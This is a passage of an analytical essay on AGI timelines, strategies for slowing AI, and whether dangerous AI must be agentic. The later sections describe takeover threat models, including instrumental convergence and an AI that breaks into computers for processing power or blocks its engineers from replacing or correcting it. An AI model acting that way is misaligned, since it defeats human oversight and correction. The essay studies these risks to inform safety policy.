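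Even if AI speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three steps: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI. If a 10 per cent rise in research effort leads, through these steps, to a further rise of 8 per cent, the next rise is 6.4 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero. If it leads to a further rise of 12 per cent, each rise is bigger than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

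The middle step is the least certain, because researchers need compute to run experiments, and a million automated researchers with too few chips would spend their time waiting. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but that it could still become one later. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only in very large training runs. Davidson therefore takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration up to superintelligence.

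### The case for 2027

Lifland and colleagues treat the METR report as the biggest reason for their new date. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

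They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave the summer of 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date when the histories also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

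These methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on the estimate of 1.7, which is based on METR's guess of 80 per cent and its figure for Anthropic's models alone. If we use the figure for all developers, 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.4<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.3. All the dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, which is another reason for caution. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's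 median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. 80,000 Hours' July interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives his median for fully automated AI research as the end of 2028, and four months later the group favoured 2027.

This group openly revises its forecast when evidence arrives, which is good practice. But dates that move by years within twelve months can easily move again, so planners should treat 2027 as one serious possibility among several.

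Patel's change of mind adds a little to the case for shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the new estimate. Patel is reading the same public results as everyone else, so the change suggests that those results are persuasive but isn't a separate measurement of AI progress.

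### The case for more time

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the latest dates, partly because its bar is so high. AI could qualify as AGI and still fail to beat 90th-percentile professionals in one or two occupations. The panel also answered before the year's best mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Its medians still have some value, because the experts and superforecasters had already seen several years of rapid progress when they said they expected the last occupations to take decades.

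Erdil's forecast is from November, so it can't be out of date in the same way. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. So even a forecaster with a fairly late median can think there may be almost no time left.

The inputs to AI development could also grow more slowly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to decline, which would slow progress unless research done by AI made up for it. Rising spending has driven most of the growth in compute, and no company can keep multiplying its spending for long.

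Another argument for longer timelines is that present methods lack something essential. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone, argued in 2023 that AGI depends on a set of major ideas about intelligence, comparable to the idea of probability or search. In his view, people find such ideas one after another, each building on the last, and only a few thinkers are good at finding them. If so, adding chips and ordinary researchers would do little to bring AGI closer.

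Benson-Tilsen is not certain that humanity lacks the ideas needed for AGI, and mainly disputes the reasons people give for thinking it has them. Some people argue that every known obstacle has fallen, but Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge doesn't stand merely because nobody can see what would knock it down. Others argue that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as practice against copies of itself, and that researchers already have it in some form. But an early version may be far weaker than the full version people imagine. The success of methods that exploit large amounts of compute doesn't show that humanity has the ideas either, since somebody still has to invent the methods.

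Mathematics is a fair test, because hard open problems usually need new ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in the physics of black holes.

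These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They also weaken the claim that extra workers can barely speed up work that proceeds one idea at a time, because thousands of agents did in days what mathematicians had failed to do in decades. If AI can supply the missing ideas, a shortage of great human thinkers no longer limits how fast research moves.

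Benson-Tilsen's argument still holds in a narrower form. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, so the origin of the central idea is in dispute. More importantly, a mathematician starts with a precise question and can have a computer check the proof, while someone looking for a missing idea about intelligence has neither advantage. METR also found that AI was still well behind people on open-ended work. The argument is a reason to keep some probability on AGI arriving in later decades, but a much weaker one than it was in 2023.

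### Weighing lead time against a timeline

A planner does not have to decide which forecaster is right. If L is a strategy's lead time, counted from the decision to adopt it, and T is the time until AGI arrives without it, the strategy can help only when T is greater than L. Its expected value is therefore

chance that T > L × benefit if it takes effect in time

The distribution below illustrates what a planner at the end of 2026 might believe after giving some weight to all the forecasts but the most weight to recent evidence. Its median falls in late 2030.

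| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it arrives later still |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 35% | 65% |
| 2029–2031 | 25% | 40% |
| 2032–2036 | 15% | 25% |
| 2037–2046 | 12% | 13% |
| 2047 or later, or never | 13% | |

Suppose the planner has three options. A national licensing law would take two years and, if it came into force in time, would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A treaty with inspectors would take five years and lower it by 4 points. A reform of schooling would take twenty years and also lower it by 4 points. Multiplying each reduction by the chance that the option takes effect in time gives an expected reduction of 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 points for the law, 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for the treaty and 0.13 × 4 = 0.52 for the reform.

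The treaty is the best option even though it would probably come too late, so a planner who rejected every strategy expected to take effect after the median date for AGI would have missed it. The school reform would have to lower the risk by 10 points to equal the law, and the same discount applies to any strategy that works by changing people's general habits and ambitions.

Different timelines change the ranking. Someone whose forecast is closer to that of Lifland and colleagues might see a 70 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and an 85 per cent chance by the end of 2031. They would value the law and the treaty at 0.6 points each, and the reform at almost nothing. Someone who shared the panel's median of 2050 would think the reform more likely than not to be in time, and would value it at more than 2 points.

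AGI may be the wrong deadline for this rule, because the Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive months or years earlier, and a company with automated researchers might then move too fast for any new law to catch up. A measure that takes effect just before AGI also delays it very little. Halving the pace of progress gains one year if AGI was a year away, and ten years if it was ten years away.

Strategies also affect each other. A short pause is valuable partly because it gives slower, stronger measures more time to take effect. If a quick measure delayed every date in the table by three years, the five-year treaty would arrive in time whenever AGI was otherwise more than two years away. The treaty's chance of arriving in time would rise from 40 to 65 per cent, and its value from 1.6 to 2.6 points.

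Benson-Tilsen points out another mistake funders can make, even with a perfect forecast. If they each rank projects separately and fund only the top few, they will all choose projects that produce results within ten years, and nobody will start the ones that need thirty. Funders who agree that AGI is probably close should still divide the work, so that a few of them prepare for the chance that it is far off.

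## Slowing AI by reducing human agency

A general loss of human agency should delay AGI, because fewer people would found companies, raise money or keep at hard problems for years. Such a loss could come from worse schooling, a culture that discouraged ambition, or laws that made every new venture difficult.

Nobody seems to have published a serious case for deliberately reducing human agency to slow AI, though the idea has come up in passing. When Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether slower growth would make the world safer, a reader asked whether an anti-intellectual culture would help too. A forum writer who signs as H.F. came closer to a full proposal by asking why humanity could not accept its condition as it was before advanced AI. H.F. described a future in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more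 than 10,000 years, without AGI or greatly extended lives. But H.F. wanted people to give up particular technologies, not to become less capable in general, and by January 2024 no longer believed that anyone could stall technology permanently.

The serious arguments are about related measures, such as changing people's motives, watching them more closely, choosing not to make them smarter, and slowing the economy.

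### Changing motives and policing behaviour

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would very probably devastate civilisation under present political conditions, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing grave harm and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. The hypothesis is that if people keep inventing under those conditions, they will eventually draw one.

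Bostrom lists four ways to make such a world safe:

- restrict technological development
- narrow the range of motives that people have
- establish extremely effective preventive policing
- establish effective global governance

Any of the first three could reduce human agency. Bostrom calls general restriction "exceedingly unpromising", because almost everyone would have to stop inventing, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, a government could discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium without hindering the rest of physics.

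Changing people's motives also seems unlikely to reduce the danger much. Suppose an invention lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people. If half as many people wanted to use it, Bostrom thinks a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in the danger is more plausible than a 50 per cent one. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to bring down civilisation, and halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving covers 0.3 of one order, or about 8 per cent of the range.

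Similarly, if one capable company can build AGI, halving the number of people who want to build it may not prevent its development.

Bostrom also considers harm that ordinary people do for ordinary reasons. In his example, an action saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but destroys civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. The rewards for building advanced AI are far larger than that.

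Changing motives works best when only a few parties have the dangerous power. Bostrom's example is making a handful of powerful states more peaceful. AI is closer to this case, since few companies can afford the largest training runs. But then the sensible course is to persuade or regulate those companies, and making everyone else less ambitious would achieve nothing.

Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean states monitoring their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and make people guarded and conventional, and takes no position on whether the benefits would outweigh such harms. It would also take many years to set up, in addition to the time needed to win political support. It targets individuals and small groups, whereas large companies lead AI development and governments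 encourage them. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might well worsen dangerous rivalry between states, and names AI among the technologies that could cause such rivalry.

### Declining to make people cleverer

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it could be dangerous to enhance people's thinking, for instance with drugs or genetic changes, without also enhancing their morals. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011) restates and defends the argument, which begins from the claim that harming is easier than helping. A life depends on many things staying in place, and removing just one can end it. Scientific progress gives more and more people the means to do enormous harm, and in a large population somebody will be wicked enough to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and nobody yet knows how to improve human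 morals enough to remove the danger, so Persson and Savulescu conclude that faster science is in one respect a change for the worse.

This argument is about whether to add to human abilities, so it would not justify reducing the abilities people already have. Persson and Savulescu do not even recommend delaying cognitive enhancement. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, took them to want it put on hold until moral enhancement was perfect. They replied that this would be incoherent, because scientists need further advances to find a way to improve morals, and faster science might be necessary to find one in time. They did go further than before by suggesting that, ever since people acquired the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, technological development has been bad overall for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive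 and Moral Enhancement*, make the same objection to the 2008 argument, that delaying cognitive progress would also delay the moral enhancement Persson and Savulescu consider urgent.

In any case, the argument applies poorly to AI because it concerns a wicked minority, while the main fear about AGI is that well-meaning developers will lose control of it. Harris objected that stupidity and incompetence can be as dangerous as wickedness, and Persson and Savulescu agreed. If the most likely cause of disaster is a mistake made under competitive pressure, clearer thinking would help prevent it.

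### Slowing the whole economy

Yudkowsky's 2013 essay is the closest to an argument for reducing general capacity, though it is about economic growth. He thought that extra people and computing power would speed up ordinary AI research more than safety research, because more of the steps in safety research depend on earlier results. A richer world would therefore have done less safety work by the time dangerous AI arrived, and he would have preferred a default arrival date of 2055 to one of 2035.

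He asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to increase economic growth. He wasn't recommending sabotaging the economy. He expected deliberate attempts to slow world growth to have "very small marginal effects" and thought many of them risky.

The argument depends on how growth affects researchers. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* points out that, if the population stays the same, growth mostly means each person gets more done. A researcher who spends less time driving and doing chores has more hours for thinking and can take a line of work further before retiring. That should favour research in which each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky's conclusion is stronger if growth mainly brings more researchers and more chips.

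Suppose, to use invented numbers, that everyone's effort falls by 20 per cent, and that AI research slows in proportion to the square root of effort, to 0.8<sup>0.5</sup> or about 89 per cent of its old pace. If safety research responds more weakly, with an exponent of 0.25, it slows only to 95 per cent, and researchers will have done about 6 per cent more safety work by the time AGI arrives than they would have otherwise. If it responds more strongly, with an exponent of 0.75, they will have done about 5 per cent less. So even a large fall in effort changes the amount of safety work only slightly, and the direction of the change depends on whether safety research responds more or less strongly to effort than AI research does, which is disputed.

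Economic growth is also only loosely connected to AI progress. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay noted that research is such a small part of the world economy that other influences can easily outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up military technology. Computing had also kept advancing while other fields stagnated. This objection is stronger today because spending on training runs is growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that lost a fifth of its training budget would recover the loss in about two months. Hard times might also make voters more willing to take technological risks and less patient with people who urge caution.

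### Why stagnation can be dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological development is not necessarily safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping would leave the danger in place indefinitely. Continued progress might bring a defence, and it would make people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that total risk is therefore typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, which "may easily be high".

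The reasoning applies the distinction between state hazard and step hazard to technology as a whole, where they are called state risk and transition risk. Doing the same experiments sooner does not by itself increase the total risk. But in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that faster growth raises transition risk if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

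An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. State risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and transition risk is 0.4 × g<sup>2</sup> per cent a year, so doubling the speed quadruples it. A stretch of progress that would take 100 years at today's speed takes 100/g years. The hazard added up over the whole stretch, in per cent, is

(100/g) × (0.1 + 0.4g<sup>2</sup>) = 10/g + 40g

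This is 50 at today's speed, falls to its minimum of 40 at half that speed, and rises to 104 at a tenth of today's speed. The corresponding chances of catastrophe are about 39, 33 and 65 per cent. In this example, moderate slowing reduces the risk, but near-stagnation is much worse than continuing at today's speed.

Critics have challenged the argument as it applies to AI. A reader in the forum discussion *Existential risk and economic growth* complained that the graphs in the original paper covered hundreds of years, when many people expect AI to determine the outcome within 20 to 100. Over the first century, faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction. This fits the claim in Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper that accelerating growth during a "time of perils" raises risk at first and improves humanity's chances only in the long run. A participant in the same discussion cited Carl Shulman's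 objection that the paper treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world. Competing countries and companies may not spend more on safety as they get richer.

These are good reasons not to read the result as advice to hurry AI. In an earlier version of the joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) specify that the acceleration they describe affects every sector alike. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want to slow AI while speeding up medicine and clean energy. A general reduction in human agency wouldn't achieve this, since it would delay vaccines and safer reactors along with AGI.

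### How much delay it would bring

Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of AI research varies with the square root of human effort. Quadrupling the effort would then only double the pace, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. Suppose also that some change in culture or schooling reduces effort by 20 per cent. Such changes are slow, so assume effort falls by one percentage point of its original level each year for 20 years, then stays constant.

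If AGI was T years away at the old pace, it now arrives after t years, when researchers have done the same amount of work. While effort is still falling, t satisfies

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> √(1 − 0.01s) ds = [1 − (1 − 0.01t)<sup>3/2</sup>] / 0.015 = T

With T = 5, this gives t = 5.065, a delay of about 24 days. With T = 40, researchers complete 18.96 years' worth of work in the first 20 years. They then need another 23.5 years to do the remaining 21.04 years' worth at 89 per cent of the old pace, so the delay is about 3.5 years.

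| Years until AGI at the old pace | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 days |
| 5 | 24 days |
| 10 | 3 months |
| 20 | 1.2 years |
| 40 | 3.5 years |

With five years available, the main problem is that the change happens slowly. If effort fell by the full 20 per cent overnight, the delay would be about seven months. During the first 20 years, doubling the time available roughly quadruples the delay, so the method delays AGI most when there was already plenty of time. If AGI is due in late 2030, the median of the illustrative forecast used earlier to compare lead times, the delay is about 15 days.

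These figures assume that people do all the research. As AI takes over more of it, losing a given share of human effort removes less of the total. If AI can fully replace people and supplies half the effort, losing 20 per cent of human effort removes 10 per cent of the total, and research slows by about 5 per cent instead of 11. If AI supplies 90 per cent of the effort, research slows by 1 per cent. If the human share fell evenly from 100 per cent of the work to 20 per cent over the five years before AGI, the delay would shrink from 24 days to about 11.

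Human effort would matter more if AI could not replace it in every task. People may still be much better at choosing research directions, for example, so a shortage of good human judgement could hold up thousands of automated workers. But companies would then have a strong reason to assign their best people to that work. A shortage of willing staff would also encourage them to automate sooner, which might cancel part of the delay.

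### Who would slow down

A general fall in agency is unlikely to affect everyone equally. A small, well-funded group that already believes AGI is the most important project in the world will be among the last to lose motivation. *Devil's Advocate* describes a similar effect when people leave a field for reasons of conscience. Their departure may stall a field that has too few contributors, but once a field has enough, the people who stay are, on average, less thoughtful and less conscientious. A culture that disapproved of ambition would probably have the same effect on AI research, because the researchers who cared about other people's opinions would stop first.

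Most AI development doesn't require unusual ambition. An engineer who joins an AI company because it pays twice as much is following an ordinary incentive, and so is an investor who buys its shares. Refusing often takes more initiative, because employees who resign over safety and scientists who organise a campaign for a pause are acting against the incentives around them. A population with less agency would contain fewer of these people. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Sharpe wants humanity to deliberately choose not to create an all-round superintelligence until safety and governance catch up, which people can do only if they are still able to act together deliberately.

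Safety research and government need ambitious people as much as AI companies do. It takes such people to found a testing institute, draft a law that works or spend years negotiating a treaty. AI companies can offset a loss of initiative with high salaries and automation, but a regulator on civil service pay would find that harder. Reducing human agency would therefore probably delay AGI slightly and leave the world less prepared for it.

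Having fewer options can arguably be an advantage. AI Impacts points out that a creature able to break any promise and any barrier would find it harder to make commitments, and so might miss out on the trust and cooperation they bring. A country that gives up the option of building superintelligence might gain its rivals' trust in the same way. But this depends on a particular party giving up a particular option for a purpose, and on others being able to see that it has done so. A population that has merely become less capable has not made that kind of commitment.

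People's freedom also matters for its own sake. Harris argues that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly decent person finds some acts psychologically impossible without being any less free. Their reply works for people who act on better reasons, but it does not defend a policy that reduces people's abilities or opportunities.

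Some researchers count the loss of agency among the harms that safe AI should prevent. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even an AI that does what people intend could gradually reshape their intentions and leave them with less control over their future. It calls for designers to make preserving human agency a separate goal, even at some economic cost. Anyone who shares that concern but reduces human agency to slow AI would be causing some of the harm they hope to prevent. A supporter of the policy could answer that survival is worth some loss of freedom. Many people would accept that trade if it made survival much more likely, but a few weeks of delay is too little to gain from it.

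### Strengthening human agency instead

The opposite proposal is to make people wiser and more capable, so that they handle advanced AI better. Harris considers cognitive enhancement humanity's best defence against disaster, because it improves people's ability to deal with almost anything. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* includes Adam Carter and Emma Gordon's view that cognitive and moral enhancement are too closely connected to judge a treatment simply by whether it is cognitive or moral.

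Cleverer people would also build AGI sooner. Yudkowsky made this point about economic growth, arguing that a richer world might produce more geniuses or find ways to enhance intelligence earlier, but that some of the geniuses would work on dangerous AI and the rest of science would speed up too. On the assumptions used above, though, if human effort rose by 20 per cent over 20 years instead of falling, an AGI five years away would arrive only about 22 days sooner. Losing that time would be worthwhile if people used the remaining five years noticeably better.

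Biological enhancement will probably come too late to do that. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined genetic engineering producing many extremely intelligent children within 15 years, and those children needing about another 15 to dominate AI research.

Better tools for thinking together could arrive much sooner. IEET's *Smart Policy* counts the web and email among the most powerful cognitive enhancements so far, and treats academic peer review as a way to improve collective thinking. Within a year or two, a government could train more officials to understand AI or give a safety institute better forecasting methods. This help can also go directly to the people responsible for safety, which makes it less likely to speed up everyone else.

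## Whether dangerous AI has to be agentic

A limit on AI agents would restrict what machines may do without making people any less free or ambitious. The safety it could bring depends on how much of the danger comes from agents. An AI takeover would require agents, but people could do catastrophic harm with AI that has no goals of its own, and humanity could lose control of its institutions without any machine trying to take control.

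### The three properties behind a takeover

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines how AI could permanently take power from humanity. The argument concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
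- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

People could easily stop a system without advanced capability if it tried to seize power. A system without agentic planning would have no objective that power could help it achieve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does plan, but it models only the board, so it can't plan to stop anyone from switching it off.

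A system with all three properties could work out that money, computing power and continued operation would help it achieve almost any objective. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The AIs earned rewards only for hiding or finding the hiders, but they learned to take control of blocks and ramps because this helped them win. The experiment is modest evidence, since the world was very simple and nobody knows how much the AIs were planning.

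Power-seeking makes an AI's faults harder to correct. Suppose engineers want an AI to supply two towns with electricity, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People would suffer, but the engineers could find the flaw and fix it. If the AI also broke into other computers for extra processing power, or blocked attempts to replace it, the engineers would have to fix the flaw while the AI worked against them. Carlsmith therefore considers power-seeking the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to cause an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Neither figure includes catastrophes that people cause with AI.

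The step from having objectives to seeking power is uncertain, and Carlsmith names it as one of the steps where the argument's concepts are most likely to mislead. In the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's analysis, a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would favour options that leave it more choices later, but perhaps only slightly. An agent that wants only to deliver a bottle of milk quickly has no reason to stop and gather resources. But real AI systems won't have random goals. Companies train them on human writing and for human purposes, and power is useful for many of the things humans want.

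### People using AI as a weapon

A catastrophe could also begin with a system that only answers questions:

1. A developer trains a system that beats the best experts at hacking, persuasion or weapons design.
2. A government or a criminal group gets access to it.
3. These people choose a target, make a plan and ask the system to solve the technical problems.
4. They act on its answers, and ask again when the defenders respond.
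5. The damage spreads faster than anyone can contain it, and society never recovers.

People already use sophisticated weapons that have no goals of their own. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, depended on years of human planning and intelligence work. A capable AI system could supply expertise in many fields at once, and copying it would cost very little.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate this route from takeover with two schematic formulas:

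risk from misaligned AI = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

risk from misuse = g(C, X, U, W)

Both formulas include the system's capability (C), its access to the outside world (X) and the weakness of safeguards (W). The first adds autonomy (A), persistence (P), strategic competence (S) and the degree of misalignment (M). The second adds only the severity of the harmful use (U). The formulas are meant to organise the question. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither function and warn that a variable missing from a formula may still matter. But the formulas show why making AI less autonomous might do little about misuse, while restricting its access to the outside world could reduce both risks.

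The last step of the chain, from disaster to extinction or permanent collapse, is the hardest to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster might not kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction or permanent collapse has to explain why both containment and recovery would fail.

Carlsmith argues that harm from AI that doesn't seek power is "more easily limited" because the AI won't resist correction. This doesn't apply to misuse, because the people directing the system will resist. The people and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the danger still comes from an agent, but a rule against AI agents would leave the human part in place. Defenders have some advantages against human attackers, who can direct only so many systems at once and have to communicate and move money.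 Police and intelligence services already know how to look for such activity.

Some people expect misuse to become catastrophic before AI takeover does, because misuse requires only capability, not agency. This was more plausible when few AI systems could work for long without help. By late 2026 companies were selling agents, and the leading models could often finish jobs that take a person a week. Agency has therefore not lagged far behind capability, and a long period of dangerous but non-agentic AI now seems likely only if somebody deliberately holds agency back.

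### Power in a few hands

A small group with exclusive use of the best AI could also gain lasting control over everyone else. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could weaken this dependence. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. A government that replaced them with machines would be less exposed to these risks. If it also drew most of its revenue from AI companies, it would rely less on taxing its citizens and could more easily ignore them, as some oil-rich states can.

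An elected government might start by using AI to analyse surveillance data and predict unrest. It would then need fewer analysts, so fewer people would be able to refuse or to warn the public. Police could arrest protest organisers before anyone had gathered. With no opposition left to stop it, the government could change the law so that it never has to leave office.

AI that only classifies and predicts could do all of a security service's analysis, but people would still have to make the arrests. If a service had 70,000 people who watch and analyse and 30,000 who use force, non-agentic AI might replace nearly all the analysts, but the ruler would still need the other 30,000 to obey. Robotic police and soldiers, which are agents, could replace those people too. A limit on agents would therefore preserve part of the check on tyranny that comes from a ruler needing people's obedience, provided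 the limit covered the government's own forces.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence that happens because machines replace people in the roles that gave them influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems also cannot run without human labour. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Its disappearance could play out as follows:

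1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't would lose business to rivals that do.
2. People earn less, so companies have less reason to produce what they want.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. AI makes more of the news and entertainment, and becomes many people's companion, which changes what they believe and want.
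5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so each of these changes becomes harder to reverse.
6. People can no longer command resources or change the course of events.

In a mild version, people remain comfortable but decide very little. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The state could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make citizens dependent on the state at the same time as it stopped needing them.

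They say the loss of influence can be driven "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", but by people and institutions following their own incentives. This supports the claim that no AI has to want power, but gives much less support to the stronger claim that no AI has to be an agent. In their account, managers hand investment and purchasing decisions to AI, which works too fast for people to oversee. Autonomous military units strengthen the state, and some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". An AI that runs a company's purchasing for months with little supervision is an agent, even if it is obedient.

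Humans could lose their autonomy to AI that isn't agentic, though probably more slowly and less completely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) simplifies the route to a chain in which AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, which leads to the loss of human autonomy. The more jobs AI can take without acting on its own, the less this route depends on agents. A system that only responds to requests could still put many translators out of work, and officials could approve AI-drafted laws they didn't understand.

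*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more productive than people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even with a human on every team. But as long as the assistants need someone to ask the questions and act on the answers, some people keep their wages and can refuse to cooperate.

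Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise against AI, perhaps before it has displaced many of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect AI companies' growing influence over politics and culture to weaken it. Jedlička's objection gives a reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it doesn't establish that the opposition would win. The opposition would have a better chance without AI agents, because strikes work only while employers still need staff.

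### Agency as a matter of degree

Agency comes in degrees, so dividing AI into agents and everything else is a simplification. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, and describing it as wanting a warm room adds little. A chess program compares possible futures and chooses moves that lead towards a win, but only within the game. A person can plan a career over decades and revise the plan when circumstances change. These three differ in how rich a picture of the world they have, how complex their goals are and how consistently they act on them.

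Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on four dimensions:

- autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction
- efficacy, the capacity to affect the world
- goal complexity
- generality, the range of tasks and settings a system can handle

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for autonomy adapts one that engineers use for self-driving cars. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also criticised an earlier scheme because it sorted systems into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. A driverless taxi needs little direction but does only one job, while a chatbot may discuss almost anything but be unable to act outside the conversation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats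 autonomy as "multidimensional and continuous", and as partly dependent on where people use the system. So the same model could be more of an agent in one product than in another.

A legal limit requires a threshold on these scales, and nobody knows where the danger begins. Carlsmith's argument applies only when planning and strategic awareness are strong enough to make power-seeking likely. A simple test for planning would rule out AlphaGo, which is harmless, while a much more capable system just below the threshold might be dangerous.

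Agency can also be hard to recognise. In Carlsmith's terms, a system that only answers questions can be an agent if it plans its answers to achieve an objective, but a system that writes a business plan on request is not an agent just for doing so. Training a system to predict text might produce internal planning that its designers did not intend or notice.

Several non-agentic programs can together form an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with such programs. One proposes plans, another predicts how much money each plan would make, and a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. A fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. The combined system pursues profit even though no single program does, so a regulator that examined each program separately would miss the agent.

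### How much risk a limit on agency could remove

Even a perfectly enforced limit on agency can remove only the risk that depends on AI agents. The following split uses invented numbers and assumes a 20 per cent total chance of catastrophe. Because the routes to catastrophe overlap in practice, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, each possible catastrophe counts once, under its main cause.

| Route to catastrophe | Total risk | Part that depends on AI agents | Part that doesn't |
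|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by power-seeking AI | 10 points | 10 | 0 |
| People using AI as a weapon | 3 points | 1 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 3 points | 1 | 2 |
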